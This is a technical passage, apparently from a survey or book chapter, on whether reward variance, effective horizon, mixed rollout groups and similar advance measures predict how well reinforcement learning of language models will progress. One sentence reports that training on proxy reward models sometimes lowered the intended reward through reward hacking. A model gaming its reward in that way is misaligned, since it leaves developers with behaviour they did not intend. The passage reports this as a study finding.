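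The effective horizon was worse at comparing rewards for the same task than at comparing different tasks. It was used to predict how much reward shaping would change the training time in 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older limit in the fourth row of the table had a higher correlation, 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions for DQN were also typically off by a factor of 12, whereas predicting no change was typically off by a factor of 1.9. The evidence that the effective horizon can rank tasks is thus much stronger than the evidence that it can help a designer choose between rewards.

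Starting the rollouts from a trained policy instead of a random one extends the measure to learners that have already had some training. Laidlaw and colleagues report that this version made accurate predictions for PPO on 82 tasks. But the measure applies only to deterministic tasks with a limited set of actions. It also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states, which language models depend on heavily.

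### The cost of a complete description

The effective horizon is also hard to calculate without a full table of states, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who has the table can usually calculate the best policy without reinforcement learning, so these measures are mainly useful for explaining why training succeeds or fails on known tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues could not list every state for full-length Atari games, so they ran their simple algorithm instead. It beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and at least one of them in three more, but running it is itself a form of training.

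Measures that take polynomial time can still be too slow to compute in practice. According to Conserva and Rauber, the time to calculate the diameter grows as the number of states to the power of 3.5. For a million states, that is about 10^21 operations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^5,000 different answers of 1,000 tokens.

*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (He, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) proves a limit on predicting difficulty from a short description of the problem, such as the code that computes the score, instead of from the table. It shows that predictive measures that run in polynomial time, whether exact or approximate, do not exist in general unless certain assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. Researchers widely believe such assumptions, the best known of which is that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved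 them.

A logic puzzle shows why such a limit is plausible. Suppose a hundred switches must satisfy a long list of conditions, and the score is 1 if every condition is met and 0 otherwise. If no setting works, the score is 0 everywhere and every search fails. If exactly one setting works, the score is 0 everywhere except at that setting, which makes the landscape a "needle". A fast measure that always distinguished these two cases would solve the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method.

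The theorem rules out a measure that is fast and correct on every problem, but a measure can still be both on a narrow class of problems. For a score that counts ones, for example, flipping each switch once is enough to find the best setting. A fast measure can also be usually right on the tasks people actually choose, which have far more structure than the hardest puzzles a proof can construct. The effective horizon's results on games show that useful prediction is possible on such tasks. Still, the theorem is a reason to distrust any fast measure said to work for all rewards, and to expect each measure to have counterexamples.

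### A gradient that carries almost no information

The other worst-case result concerns learning by gradient. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on parity functions. The input is a row of *d* bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. The networks were large enough to represent the solution, but their accuracy fell as *d* grew. At around 30 bits, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

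There are 2^*d* possible choices of positions, each with its own target function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how much the gradient depends on which of them is correct. Their measure is the variance of the gradient across all possible targets, with the network's parameters fixed:

variance ≤ *G*²/2^*d*

*G* is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 bits there are about a billion targets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than *G*/32,768. The rest is the same for every target, so even a large gradient can point in practically the same direction whichever target is correct.

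The reason is that any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The target affects the gradient only through its correlation with certain patterns the network computes from the input. Given a billion mutually uncorrelated functions, a pattern can correlate strongly with only a few, and its correlation with most of them must be tiny.

The experiment used ordinary supervised learning, but the bound also covers a policy that guesses "odd" or "even" and earns 1 for a correct guess, because its expected reward has a form the theorem allows. An untrained policy would be right about half the time, so its rewards would vary as much as rewards of 0 and 1 can, and a test for flat rewards would not detect a problem.

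Researchers disagree about how far this proves that parity is unlearnable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that gradient methods need exponentially many steps to succeed when each gradient contains a very small error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) objects that the result about gradients alone does not show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot learn parities, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the target from the gradients on a list of random inputs. An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), suggests that a carefully chosen initial network could learn a random parity in polynomial time. An ordinary network is still unlikely to extract the target from the gradients, even though they contain the necessary information.

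The result also depends on the choice of inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends it to any large family of nearly pairwise independent targets, with any regular network and loss function, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. Attacks on learning with errors, a problem that underlies some modern encryption, use specially chosen inputs to get a more useful gradient.

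Most ordinary tasks are much easier than this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that parity is hard because the positions are chosen at random, and that it is not hard if they are known and fixed in advance. Ordinary tasks also tend to give partial credit. A program that handles most cases correctly resembles the right program, whereas a parity guess that is wrong about one position matches the right answer only half the time, no better than chance. The warning applies mainly to rewards that require many intermediate results to all be right and give no credit for getting only some of them.

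In another of their experiments, each input was a set of images, and each image showed a line that sloped up or down. The answer was the parity of the slopes. One network received feedback only on the final answer, and another also received feedback on the slope in each image. The first learned much more slowly, and when each input contained enough images, it made no progress even after 20,000 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the second. The final answer was a correct training target in both cases, but the network needed feedback on the individual slopes to get a usable gradient.

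## When is a reward flat for the model that will be trained?

A language model has too many possible answers to score them all, but a modest sample can show whether the reward is flat around the current model. The sample gives an estimate of the reward variance, which is the spread of scores over the model's answers to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers.

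The tester estimates reward variance by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, calculating the variance of the rewards for each prompt, and averaging the results. In their 2025 study of reward models, Razin and colleagues used ten answers to each of 500 prompts. The procedure requires no known solutions, demonstrations or training.

### Why low variance makes the gradient small

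For a policy with one logit per answer, each component of the gradient is an answer's probability times its advantage. Squaring and adding the components gives a sum that closely resembles the variance:

squared length of the gradient = Σ π(*y*)² × (*r*(*y*) − average reward)²

reward variance = Σ π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − average reward)²

The only difference is that the first sum squares each probability. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it, so the gradient's length cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation. If a policy's likely answers are all equally bad, its gradient is therefore almost zero, even if its unlikely answers are much better.

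A real language model shares its parameters between answers and chooses one token at a time, using the softmax function to turn logits into probabilities. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar limit for this case:

length of the gradient ≤ 6 × *L* × *J* × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

*L* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *J* is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits. If the reward's standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish whether the policy is nearly perfect or very poor. The limit for PPO has one extra term, which is zero at the start of each round of updates.

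Common optimisers such as Adam rescale their updates, but this doesn't solve the problem because they rescale the combined gradient of a whole batch of prompts. A prompt with low variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, avoids this problem because its gradient usually stays large until the model reproduces the answers well.

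### An accurate reward with a small gradient

Suppose a policy can write three answers to a prompt. The intended reward ranks the third answer first, but the policy almost never writes it. The table compares the intended reward with two proxies. The compressed proxy ranks every pair correctly but gives the two likely answers nearly equal scores. The spread-out proxy puts the second answer above the third, so its ranking accuracy is 67%.

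| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Reward variance | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 | | |
| Intended reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.148 |
| Compressed proxy | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.00027 | 0.0032 |
| Spread-out proxy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The spread-out proxy's gradient is about 94 times as long as the compressed proxy's. If training time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, raising the average intended reward by 0.2 takes roughly 360 units with the compressed proxy and 3.6 with the spread-out one. Training on the intended reward takes about 7.2 units, because the gap between its scores for the two likely answers is half as large as the spread-out proxy's.

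The order changes if training continues. In this example, the spread-out proxy's higher variance makes training start faster. But because that proxy is less accurate, it leads the policy to the second answer, where the intended reward is only 0.5. The more accurate compressed proxy eventually leads the policy to the third answer, though only after thousands of units.

The wrongly ranked pair also has almost no effect at first. Raising the third answer's score in the spread-out proxy from 0.5 to 1.1 corrects the ranking but changes the length of the gradient by less than 0.1%. Shang and colleagues proved more generally, for their simplified policies, that if two rewards differ only on answers the initial policy rarely produces, training on either gives nearly the same policy. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so such an error can still matter in a long training run.

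Rare answers also make variance a less reliable measure of flatness. The third answer accounts for about 92% of the compressed proxy's variance but only about 2.5% of its squared gradient, because the squared gradient weights the answer by the square of its tiny probability. A reward can therefore have noticeable variance that comes almost entirely from answers too rare to guide early training. A sample of ten answers would miss the third answer 99% of the time. The variance estimated from such a sample would be at most about 0.00003, which is a better indication of how flat the reward is than the true variance.

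### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few updates. In 2025, Razin and colleagues ruled this out. They showed that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the training objective small, and these derivatives determine how fast the gradient itself can change. The gradient therefore stays small for some time, the parameters cannot move far, and no average reward can rise much. The resulting theorem is:

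time to gain a fixed amount of reward ≥ *C* / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average covers all training prompts under the initial policy. *C* depends on the size of the gain, the maximum length of an answer, *J*, and the strength of any penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The limit applies to gains in any reward, including the intended one, however accurate the proxy is.

Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. *C* is also far too small for the limit to be useful in planning a training run. For answers of up to 512 tokens and a gain of 0.2, *C* is about 10⁻⁸/*J*². If *J* grows during training, the limit becomes weaker.

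Policies with one logit per answer have a stricter limit, which uses the square root of the variance instead of the cube root. For the three-answer example, it gives minimum times of about 12 units for the compressed proxy and 0.4 for the spread-out one, well below the actual times of roughly 360 and 3.6.

By the theorem, low variance implies slow training, but high variance does not guarantee progress. The parity task described earlier is one counterexample, and a reward can also vary widely for reasons unrelated to what the designer wants.

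The theorem gives only a minimum training time, which depends on the cube root of the reward variance. *ReDit* (2025), a method that adds random noise to rewards, goes further and describes training time as inversely proportional to the variance. It reports faster training with the noise. However, noise with a mean of zero doesn't change any answer's expected reward, so it doesn't change the gradient of the expected reward. Any real speed-up must have another cause, such as the way the training algorithm normalises noisy scores.

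Noise can also inflate the measured variance, for example when a language model judge gives the same answer different scores. As with ruggedness, scoring some answers twice shows how much of the variance comes from noise.

### Prompts on which training made little progress

The 2023 study tested the theory on seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Before training, Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a near-zero standard deviation and a poor average. Two of these were NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, and ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in one sentence. The untrained models often continued the text they were given, so all their likely answers scored about equally badly.

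Reinforcement learning changed the average reward less on prompts whose rewards varied little before training. The correlation between a prompt's standard deviation before training and the size of the change in its average reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16, so the low-variance prompts were not impossible to learn. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods, because most low-variance prompts there already had high rewards and little room to improve. Low variance is therefore a warning sign only when the average reward is also low.

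Inaccurate gradients might also explain these results, because when good answers are rare, a sampled gradient may be inaccurate as well as small. To separate the two effects, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for every example. Then, for each example, they chose one label as correct and rewarded only that one. For some examples, they chose a label that the network had not learned to give, so all its likely outputs earned the same low reward.

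Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, though it had no difficulty with the others. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Razin and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that reinforcement learning needs time that grows at least as fast as 1/*s*², where *s* is the initial standard deviation, while supervised fine-tuning needs time that grows at most as fast as ln(1/*s*). For *s* = 0.01, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 4.6.

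On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with default settings reached a test reward of 0.116, and the usual adjustments did not help. Increasing the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 reduced the reward to 0.05 or less, which is unsurprising because a higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's contribution equally. Making the model's choices more random did not raise the reward on the training prompts either. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the test reward to 0.544. Shortening this first phase to 40% of the steps and 1% of the example answers preserved 96% of the reward.

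A designer who finds low variance and low average reward can therefore write a few good answers, train the model on them briefly, and measure both again. The evidence comes from models much smaller than current ones, and none of the rewards in the study was a model of human preferences.

### Changing the reward and keeping the model

In 2025, Razin and colleagues kept the model and prompts fixed and changed only the reward. The initial policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of requests with ranked answers. Asking people to judge every result would have been expensive, so the researchers used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of the intended reward.

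They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training prompts came with answers from the initial policy instead of UltraFeedback. They also flattened the intended reward by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt but almost removes the differences between their scores on that half.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
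|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Flattened intended reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Intended reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Doubling every score quadruples a reward's variance, so Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over all 5,000 sampled answers. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the intended reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts receiving higher scores than others, which doesn't help training because the policy has no effect on which prompts it receives.

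Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, without dividing by the rewards' standard deviation. They measured the gains after one epoch, which in their software meant half a pass through the 8,284 training prompts. The table below shows how those gains correlate with the properties of the rewards.

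| Property measured before training | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

Variance predicted the gain in the proxy almost perfectly. It predicted the gain in the intended reward less well, because an inaccurate proxy can rise without improving the intended reward. Averaging variance with accuracy on both sets of answers gave the best prediction of the gain in the intended reward. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the intended reward faster than training on the intended reward itself.

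These figures are less conclusive than they look. The reported rank correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six rewards (the five trained models and the flattened one). With six points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The five trained models also rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so their ranks alone cannot show which property mattered.

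Only the flattened reward separates accuracy from flatness, and Razin and colleagues built it for that purpose. It shows that a perfectly accurate reward can be a poor choice for a short run, as the theorem predicts, but it does not show how often reward models in normal use are both accurate and flat. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and progress depends on which reward models are compared. The main trends held with a smaller policy, a different stand-in for the intended reward, different data for the initial fine-tuning, and another way of normalising the scores.

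The advantage of high variance also faded in longer runs. When Razin and colleagues trained on the proxies, the intended reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Training on the more accurate rewards typically reached the same intended reward with less change to the initial policy. A developer can therefore give more weight to variance in a short run and to accuracy in a longer one.

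### When the algorithm rescales the scores

How much reward variance matters also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, so multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 has almost no effect on the update. In the three-answer example, about 98% of groups of sixteen answers don't contain the third answer. For those groups, the compressed and spread-out proxies give the same advantages, so the 94-fold difference between their gradients disappears.

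This seriously limits the use of raw variance to predict GRPO runs. By the same reasoning, GRPO would largely undo the flattening in the experiment with Pythia. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to compare publicly available reward models, but they did not report testing the flattened reward with it.

However, rescaling cannot add information. Suppose a reward model scores good answers 0.01 higher than bad ones, but irrelevant differences in wording change its scores by 0.05. GRPO enlarges both differences by the same factor, so most comparisons still depend on wording. For GRPO, score differences due to quality should therefore be large compared with irrelevant ones. Variance alone cannot show whether they are, but measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers helps.

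Razin and colleagues similarly found in preliminary experiments that raising the variance by multiplying every reward by a constant did not change the trends, probably because this amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient as much as the signal. They suggest training reward models to widen the margins between the rewards for good and bad answers, but how best to do this is still an open question.

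### Flat for one model and steep for another

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the same reward can be flat for one model and steep for another. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, P and Q, and a reward gives 1 to P and −1 to everything else. The variance is about 0.89 for a model that writes P a third of the time, and about 0.000004 for one that writes P once in a million attempts. A reward that favours Q instead could suit the second model much better. Razin and colleagues used rewards of this form to prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, even when the policies start with the same average intended reward.

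They then trained several models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that most increased the intended reward depended on the initial policy and was not always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the highest intended reward.

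*RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark of reward models, supports the general point, though it did not test variance. It found that a reward model's results in reinforcement learning depend on whether it comes from the same model lineage as the policy. The benchmark's scores predicted performance much better in best-of-N sampling, where the policy generates several answers and the one with the highest reward is kept, than in reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, because choosing the best of a fixed set requires only a correct ranking. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, however close together its scores are.

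Changing the prompt can also make a reward less flat. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow instructions, while a larger model scored its answers against a list of criteria. Before each pass through the 4,000 prompts, the larger model compared two of the small model's answers to each prompt. If it found no difference in quality, it added a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list. The prompts it selected did have lower reward variance than the others, as well as higher average rewards.

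Averaged over three benchmarks, the resulting model scored 51.96, compared with 50.51 after training on the original prompts and 49.12 before training. Making the prompts harder without checking the policy's answers gave 50.24, slightly worse than using the original prompts. Adding requirements to every prompt, or to randomly chosen ones, was also less effective than adding them to prompts whose answers looked alike. The differences are small, and the published margins of error cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. Still, the results suggest that it is worth checking for flatness with the model that will be trained.

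An average over prompts can hide the problem. The flattened reward in the Pythia experiment had an average variance of 0.111, although half of its prompts had almost none. Examining the variance and average reward of each prompt separately would reveal this and show which prompts need different wording, example answers or a different reward. But Kim and colleagues point out that a fixed set of prompts tends to become less suitable as the policy improves, so a reward that separates the policy's answers well before training may stop doing so later.

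## Do a few rollouts show whether there is anything to reinforce?

Many rewards for mathematics and programming are pass or fail, giving 1 if the final answer matches or the tests pass and 0 otherwise. How flat such a reward is on a given prompt depends on the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds. The reward variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and approaches zero when nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. A tester can estimate *p* as the fraction of sampled rollouts that succeed. The check matters most when successes are rare, but a small sample is then likely to contain none.

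### The chance of a mixed group

GRPO learns from a prompt only if the group of rollouts is mixed, meaning that they don't all receive the same reward. With *G* independent rollouts, subtracting the chance that all succeed and the chance that all fail gives:

probability of a mixed group = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Success rate | Reward variance | Bits per rollout | Mixed groups, *G* = 8 | Mixed groups, *G* = 64 |
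|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

A success rate of 99% gives the same figures as 1%. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but each uses more rollouts. At a success rate of 1%, splitting 64 rollouts into eight groups of eight produces an average of 0.62 mixed groups, compared with 0.47 for a single group of 64.

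The third column measures information. At a success rate of *p*, a pass/fail grade carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is at most one bit, and only about 0.08 at a success rate of 1%, so a hundred rollouts at that rate provide about eight bits.

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, blame this limit for a failed training run. Their model checks whether a source document supports a claim, and its output includes matching passages, reasoning steps and a verdict. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model did not improve in 350 training steps. They argue that this reward reduces the quality of the whole answer to a single bit, so sound reasoning with the wrong verdict scores the same as unreadable output. With a reward that combined several parts, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 64.9 to 69.0.

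But counting bits doesn't show what the information is about. Parts worth 70% of the new score checked only form, such as whether the model had filled in each field with enough text. A reward decided by a coin flip would provide a full bit per rollout but no guidance. A low count can also mislead, because a pretrained model may need very little information to start using a behaviour it already has.

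### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs to learn a rare behaviour. They built a text puzzle where a key normally opens a chest four times in five. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch. They trained small language models from scratch, each on nine million games, and varied how often the switch after two failures appeared in those games, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000.

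They then trained the models with GRPO, usually for 102,400 attempts. The puzzle had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. The model learned to switch tools on all nine rules in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138, and on some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from successes on other rules.

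The best predictor of whether a run would "take off" in this way was the expected number of successful groups, calculated before training:

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − *q*)^*G*]

The sum covers every group in the planned run, and *q* is the initial model's chance of switching at the right time and winning on that group's problem. Each term is the chance of at least one such win in the group, which is called pass@k for language models. Across 400 runs, the chance of take-off was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

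The number of winning attempts was a worse predictor, because a second win in the same group added little. With the same number of attempts, nine out of ten runs took off with groups of 4, but only one out of ten did with groups of 256. Repeating the 400 problems from those large-group runs eight times made all ten runs take off. More training also helped when the switch was rare. When it occurred in one decision in 232, no run took off with the usual amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted it partly to those runs.

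The threshold of 35 is specific to their setting. Successful groups remained the best predictor under all twelve changes to the training recipe, but a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many. The largest model, at 85 million parameters, was far smaller than the language models companies train today.

A successful group in this sense also differs from a mixed group. When the switch was very rare, some groups must still have been mixed, because GRPO cannot change the model without mixed groups. But the successes in them came almost entirely from the key, and training removed between a quarter and a half of the model's small probability of switching. A tester should therefore read the successful rollouts as well as count them, to see whether they contain the behaviour training is supposed to reinforce.

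### What a sample without successes can rule out

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) used rollouts to test an intermediate reward before training on it. The proposed reward was the fraction of hidden tests that a software-repair agent's changes caused to pass. Such a reward can help when every attempt in a group fails, but only if some attempts get further than others. In two thirds of the 48 tasks, only one test had to change from fail to pass, so the fraction was the same as a pass/fail grade. On the remaining tasks, all 156 rollouts of a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero. The proposed reward had no variance in the sample and would have added nothing to the first updates.

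If every attempt had the same chance *p* of scoring above zero, independently of the others, the chance of 156 zeros would be (1 − *p*)^156. That is 5% when *p* is about 1.9%, so the result rules out only rates above 1.9% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a rate of 1.9%, about one in seven groups of eight attempts would be mixed, which could be enough to start learning. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

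The 156 rollouts came from about sixteen tasks, roughly ten per task, so they were not independent draws on one prompt. Ten zeros on a single task are consistent with the model scoring above zero on up to 26% of attempts at that task. If the model always earns partial credit on some tasks and never on others, the sample amounts to only about sixteen observations, and up to 17% of similar tasks could still give partial credit.

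The puzzle experiments show that a sample of this size can miss rare successes. With groups of 4, the usual budget covers 25,600 groups, so 35 successful groups is about one in 730, or an average *q* of about 0.034% per attempt. At that rate, a sample of 156 rollouts would contain no success 95% of the time, although the run would have an even chance of taking off. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided the problem by reading each action's probability directly from the model, since the game offers only a short list of actions. For free-form answers, a tester would have to sample about 29,000 rollouts to expect ten successes, which is more than a quarter of the rollouts in the training run.

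A small sample can thus show that there is plenty to reinforce, but it can't show that there is nothing.

### Making the sample resemble training

As with reward variance, an average over prompts can mislead. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, and the formula gives 99% mixed groups of eight when there are actually none. Yuan and colleagues report an average success rate of about 37% before training, which would make 97% of their groups mixed if every prompt were equally hard. A low average therefore can't explain why their run stalled. Either most prompts had success rates near 0% or 100%, or something else caused the stall.

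Sampling groups exactly as training would and counting the mixed ones is safer, because it requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. Eight rollouts on each of 200 randomly chosen prompts, 1,600 in total, estimate the share of mixed groups to within about seven percentage points.

The rollouts should also use the same sampling temperature as training. A language model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. Suppose a solution depends on one step that the model takes 1% of the time at temperature 1, and the model has only one alternative. The probability of taking that step rises to 2.1% at temperature 1.2 and falls to 0.14% at 0.7. A long answer also contains many ordinary steps, and a higher temperature makes mistakes on those more likely. Published benchmark scores often use temperature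 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. All attempts at a prompt are then essentially identical, so these scores are little help in predicting how often groups will be mixed.

Limits on length can matter even more. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle in which a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. A sample full of zeros may therefore result from a short limit or a faulty answer checker rather than a hard task. A limit can also be too long. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues shortened their games from 20 moves to between 4 and 7 for reinforcement learning, because every attempt would have won under the longer limit.

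Success rates can also rise or fall once training starts. In the puzzle, after 100 steps of training on problems repeated eight times, the chance of a winning switch on new problems grew 2.5-fold. In runs without repeats, it fell to 0.7 of its starting value.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, sampling five answers per question. At the start, fewer than 5% of its answers matched the reference exactly, and this rate peaked at around 21% during training. If all questions were equally hard, the share of groups containing both right and wrong answers would have risen from about 21% to about 69%. The pass/fail reward evidently gave enough signal for the model to start improving.

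### A checklist written after a failed run

Verma's book also describes a run that should never have started. The reward was 0.000 for all 156 training steps (the match with Li and Shi's 156 rollouts is a coincidence). The task was far beyond the model, so every attempt failed, no group was mixed and no update had any effect. Verma afterwards drew up six rules to follow before launching a run:

1. Choose a task that the model already solves sometimes.
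2. Make sure the reward can differ between attempts at the same prompt.
3. Start at a difficulty where some attempts succeed and others fail, and raise it as the model improves.
4. Use a reward that a program can verify.
5. Confirm that early groups are mixed before trusting any training step.
6. Decide in advance when to stop. If the first sample or the first *N* steps produce no rewards above zero and no mixed groups, change the task.

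The last rule doesn't specify *N*, but a designer can set it using the sampling limits above. A designer who thinks a success rate of 0.1% would be enough to learn from should see about 3,000 failures before giving up. If a rate below 1% would be useless, 300 failures are enough.

Another of Verma's runs shows why the rule requires mixed groups to be completely absent, not just scarce. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on competition mathematics, and about 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero gradient. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was improving steadily. These are one practitioner's accounts of individual runs, not controlled experiments, but the formula for mixed groups explains both outcomes.

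### What the remedies change

When a check finds too few mixed groups, the available remedies change different quantities, so a second check has to measure the right one.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Success rate in training | Initial success rate on the hard tasks |
| Demonstrations | Success rate, by teaching missing behaviour | The reward |
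| Intermediate rewards | Variance among failed attempts | Initial success rate |
| Prompt filtering | Share of mixed groups in each batch | Success rate on each prompt |
| Larger groups | Chance that each group is mixed | Success rate per rollout |

Filtering can require many extra rollouts. Dynamic sampling, a common version, discards groups that are not mixed and generates more until the batch is full. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups of eight to find a mixed one. Li and Shi tested the method on a sequence of file operations that the model initially completed about 8% of the time. Without filtering, 65% of updates had no effect because every attempt had failed. Dynamic sampling lowered that share only to 54% while generating 5.6 times as many rollouts. An intermediate reward for verified progress lowered it to 8% without any extra rollouts.

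Filtering prompts once, before training, takes less compute but makes mistakes that training cannot correct. A designer who drops every prompt with no success in eight rollouts has a 43% chance of dropping a prompt with a 10% success rate, even though that prompt would be useful from the start.

Partial credit also helped the small search agent. Jayadas and colleagues compared an exact-match reward with two that gave credit for overlapping words. After up to 180 training steps, the share of exact matches on test questions had risen from 9.2% to an average of 27.1% with the exact-match reward, and to 30.5% and 30.7% with the other two. The exact-match reward came last in all three repetitions, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. But Jayadas and colleagues did not record the variance within groups, and they acknowledge that larger groups might have solved the problem without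 partial credit. With sixteen attempts per question, the formula gives about 53% mixed groups at the start, up from 21%.

An intermediate reward can give the rollouts in a group different rewards without making the goal any more reachable. Li and Shi built a task where an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. Otherwise the system reported success but wrote nothing. The initial model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule. With the intermediate reward, about a quarter of updates were no longer empty, yet the agent never completed the task. With a single demonstration added, it succeeded on every new example.

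They saw a similar gap when training a smaller model on software repair. Rewarding the model for running tests and making edits led it to take those actions four to ten times as often, but it still solved essentially no tasks.

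## How well do advance measures predict what training improves?

A sample of rollouts can show whether the first updates will have anything to reinforce. A designer usually also needs to predict whether the run will learn at all, how good the final model will be, and which problems it will get better at. A measure can predict one of these well and be useless for another. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of three models from 10%, 30% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 60%. Ranking the models by initial accuracy gives the correct order for final accuracy but the reverse order for improvement.

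### Pass@k before and after training

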